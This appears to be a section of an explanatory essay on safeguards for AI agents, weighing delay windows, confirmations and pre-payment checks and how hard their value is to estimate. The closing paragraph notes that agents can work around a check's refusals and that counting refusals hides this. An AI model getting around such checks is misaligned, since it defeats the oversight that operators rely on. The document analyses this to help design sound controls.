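A delay works well for deleting a live database. If the system hides the data immediately, programs fail and people notice, as they do when an encryption key is disabled. Cancelling the deletion restores the data because the host still has it. Keeping deleted data for two more days usually takes only some extra storage.

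A wrong payment doesn't cause anything to fail, so the company may not learn of it until the unpaid supplier complains about an overdue invoice. If the payment was instant, the money is already in someone else's account, and getting it back may depend on the recipient or the banks. Holding every payment for ten days would catch half the mistakes, but it would also delay the 999 correct payments in every 1,000. For payments like these, the useful checks come before the money leaves.

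Even for deletions, cancelling may not prevent the whole loss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats consequences that remain after a system is restored as a separate problem, and suggests measuring them along with the delay in detecting the error. At PocketOS, for example, the restored data came too late for Saturday's rentals.

People also need to know when to check. In the initial study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check on an agent, even though they could take control of it at any time. A notice that names the deleted item and the deadline for cancelling would help, though people can learn to ignore notices.

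A delay window can work well alongside a confirmation because it relies on different evidence. Someone who approved deleting a database, thinking it was a test copy, may discover the mistake when the live service fails. If the confirmation stops 5% of harmful deletions and the window catches 80% of the rest, together they stop 81%.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Companies seldom know p. If none of an agent's first 1,000 payments went wrong, p could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the payment example with d at 17%, the check would prevent an average loss of between $0 and $2.55 per payment, so the company could not tell whether it was worth the 40-cent cost.

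L is just as hard to estimate when losses vary widely. The formula gives the same value to preventing a $5,000 loss once in 1,000 payments and a $5 million loss once in a million. A small company might survive many $5,000 losses but not a single $5 million loss, so it has good reason to set a hard limit on large payments even if the average loss doesn't justify one.

Planted requests would give a better estimate of d than reviewers' own impressions, which are a poor guide. In the early interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, users accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly and recognized these lapses only in retrospect.

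How much checking an agent's work needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A gate can also change how much people use the agent. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopted it may already have been more productive. If a gate reduced the harm per action by 20% but people let the agent take 25% more actions, the total harm would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). People may also check the agent's work less carefully because they trust the gate.

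Agents can also work around a check. If an agent gets around one refusal in ten, a check that refuses 17% of harmful actions prevents only about 15% of them. A company that counts refusals will not see this difference unless it also records what the agent did after each one.
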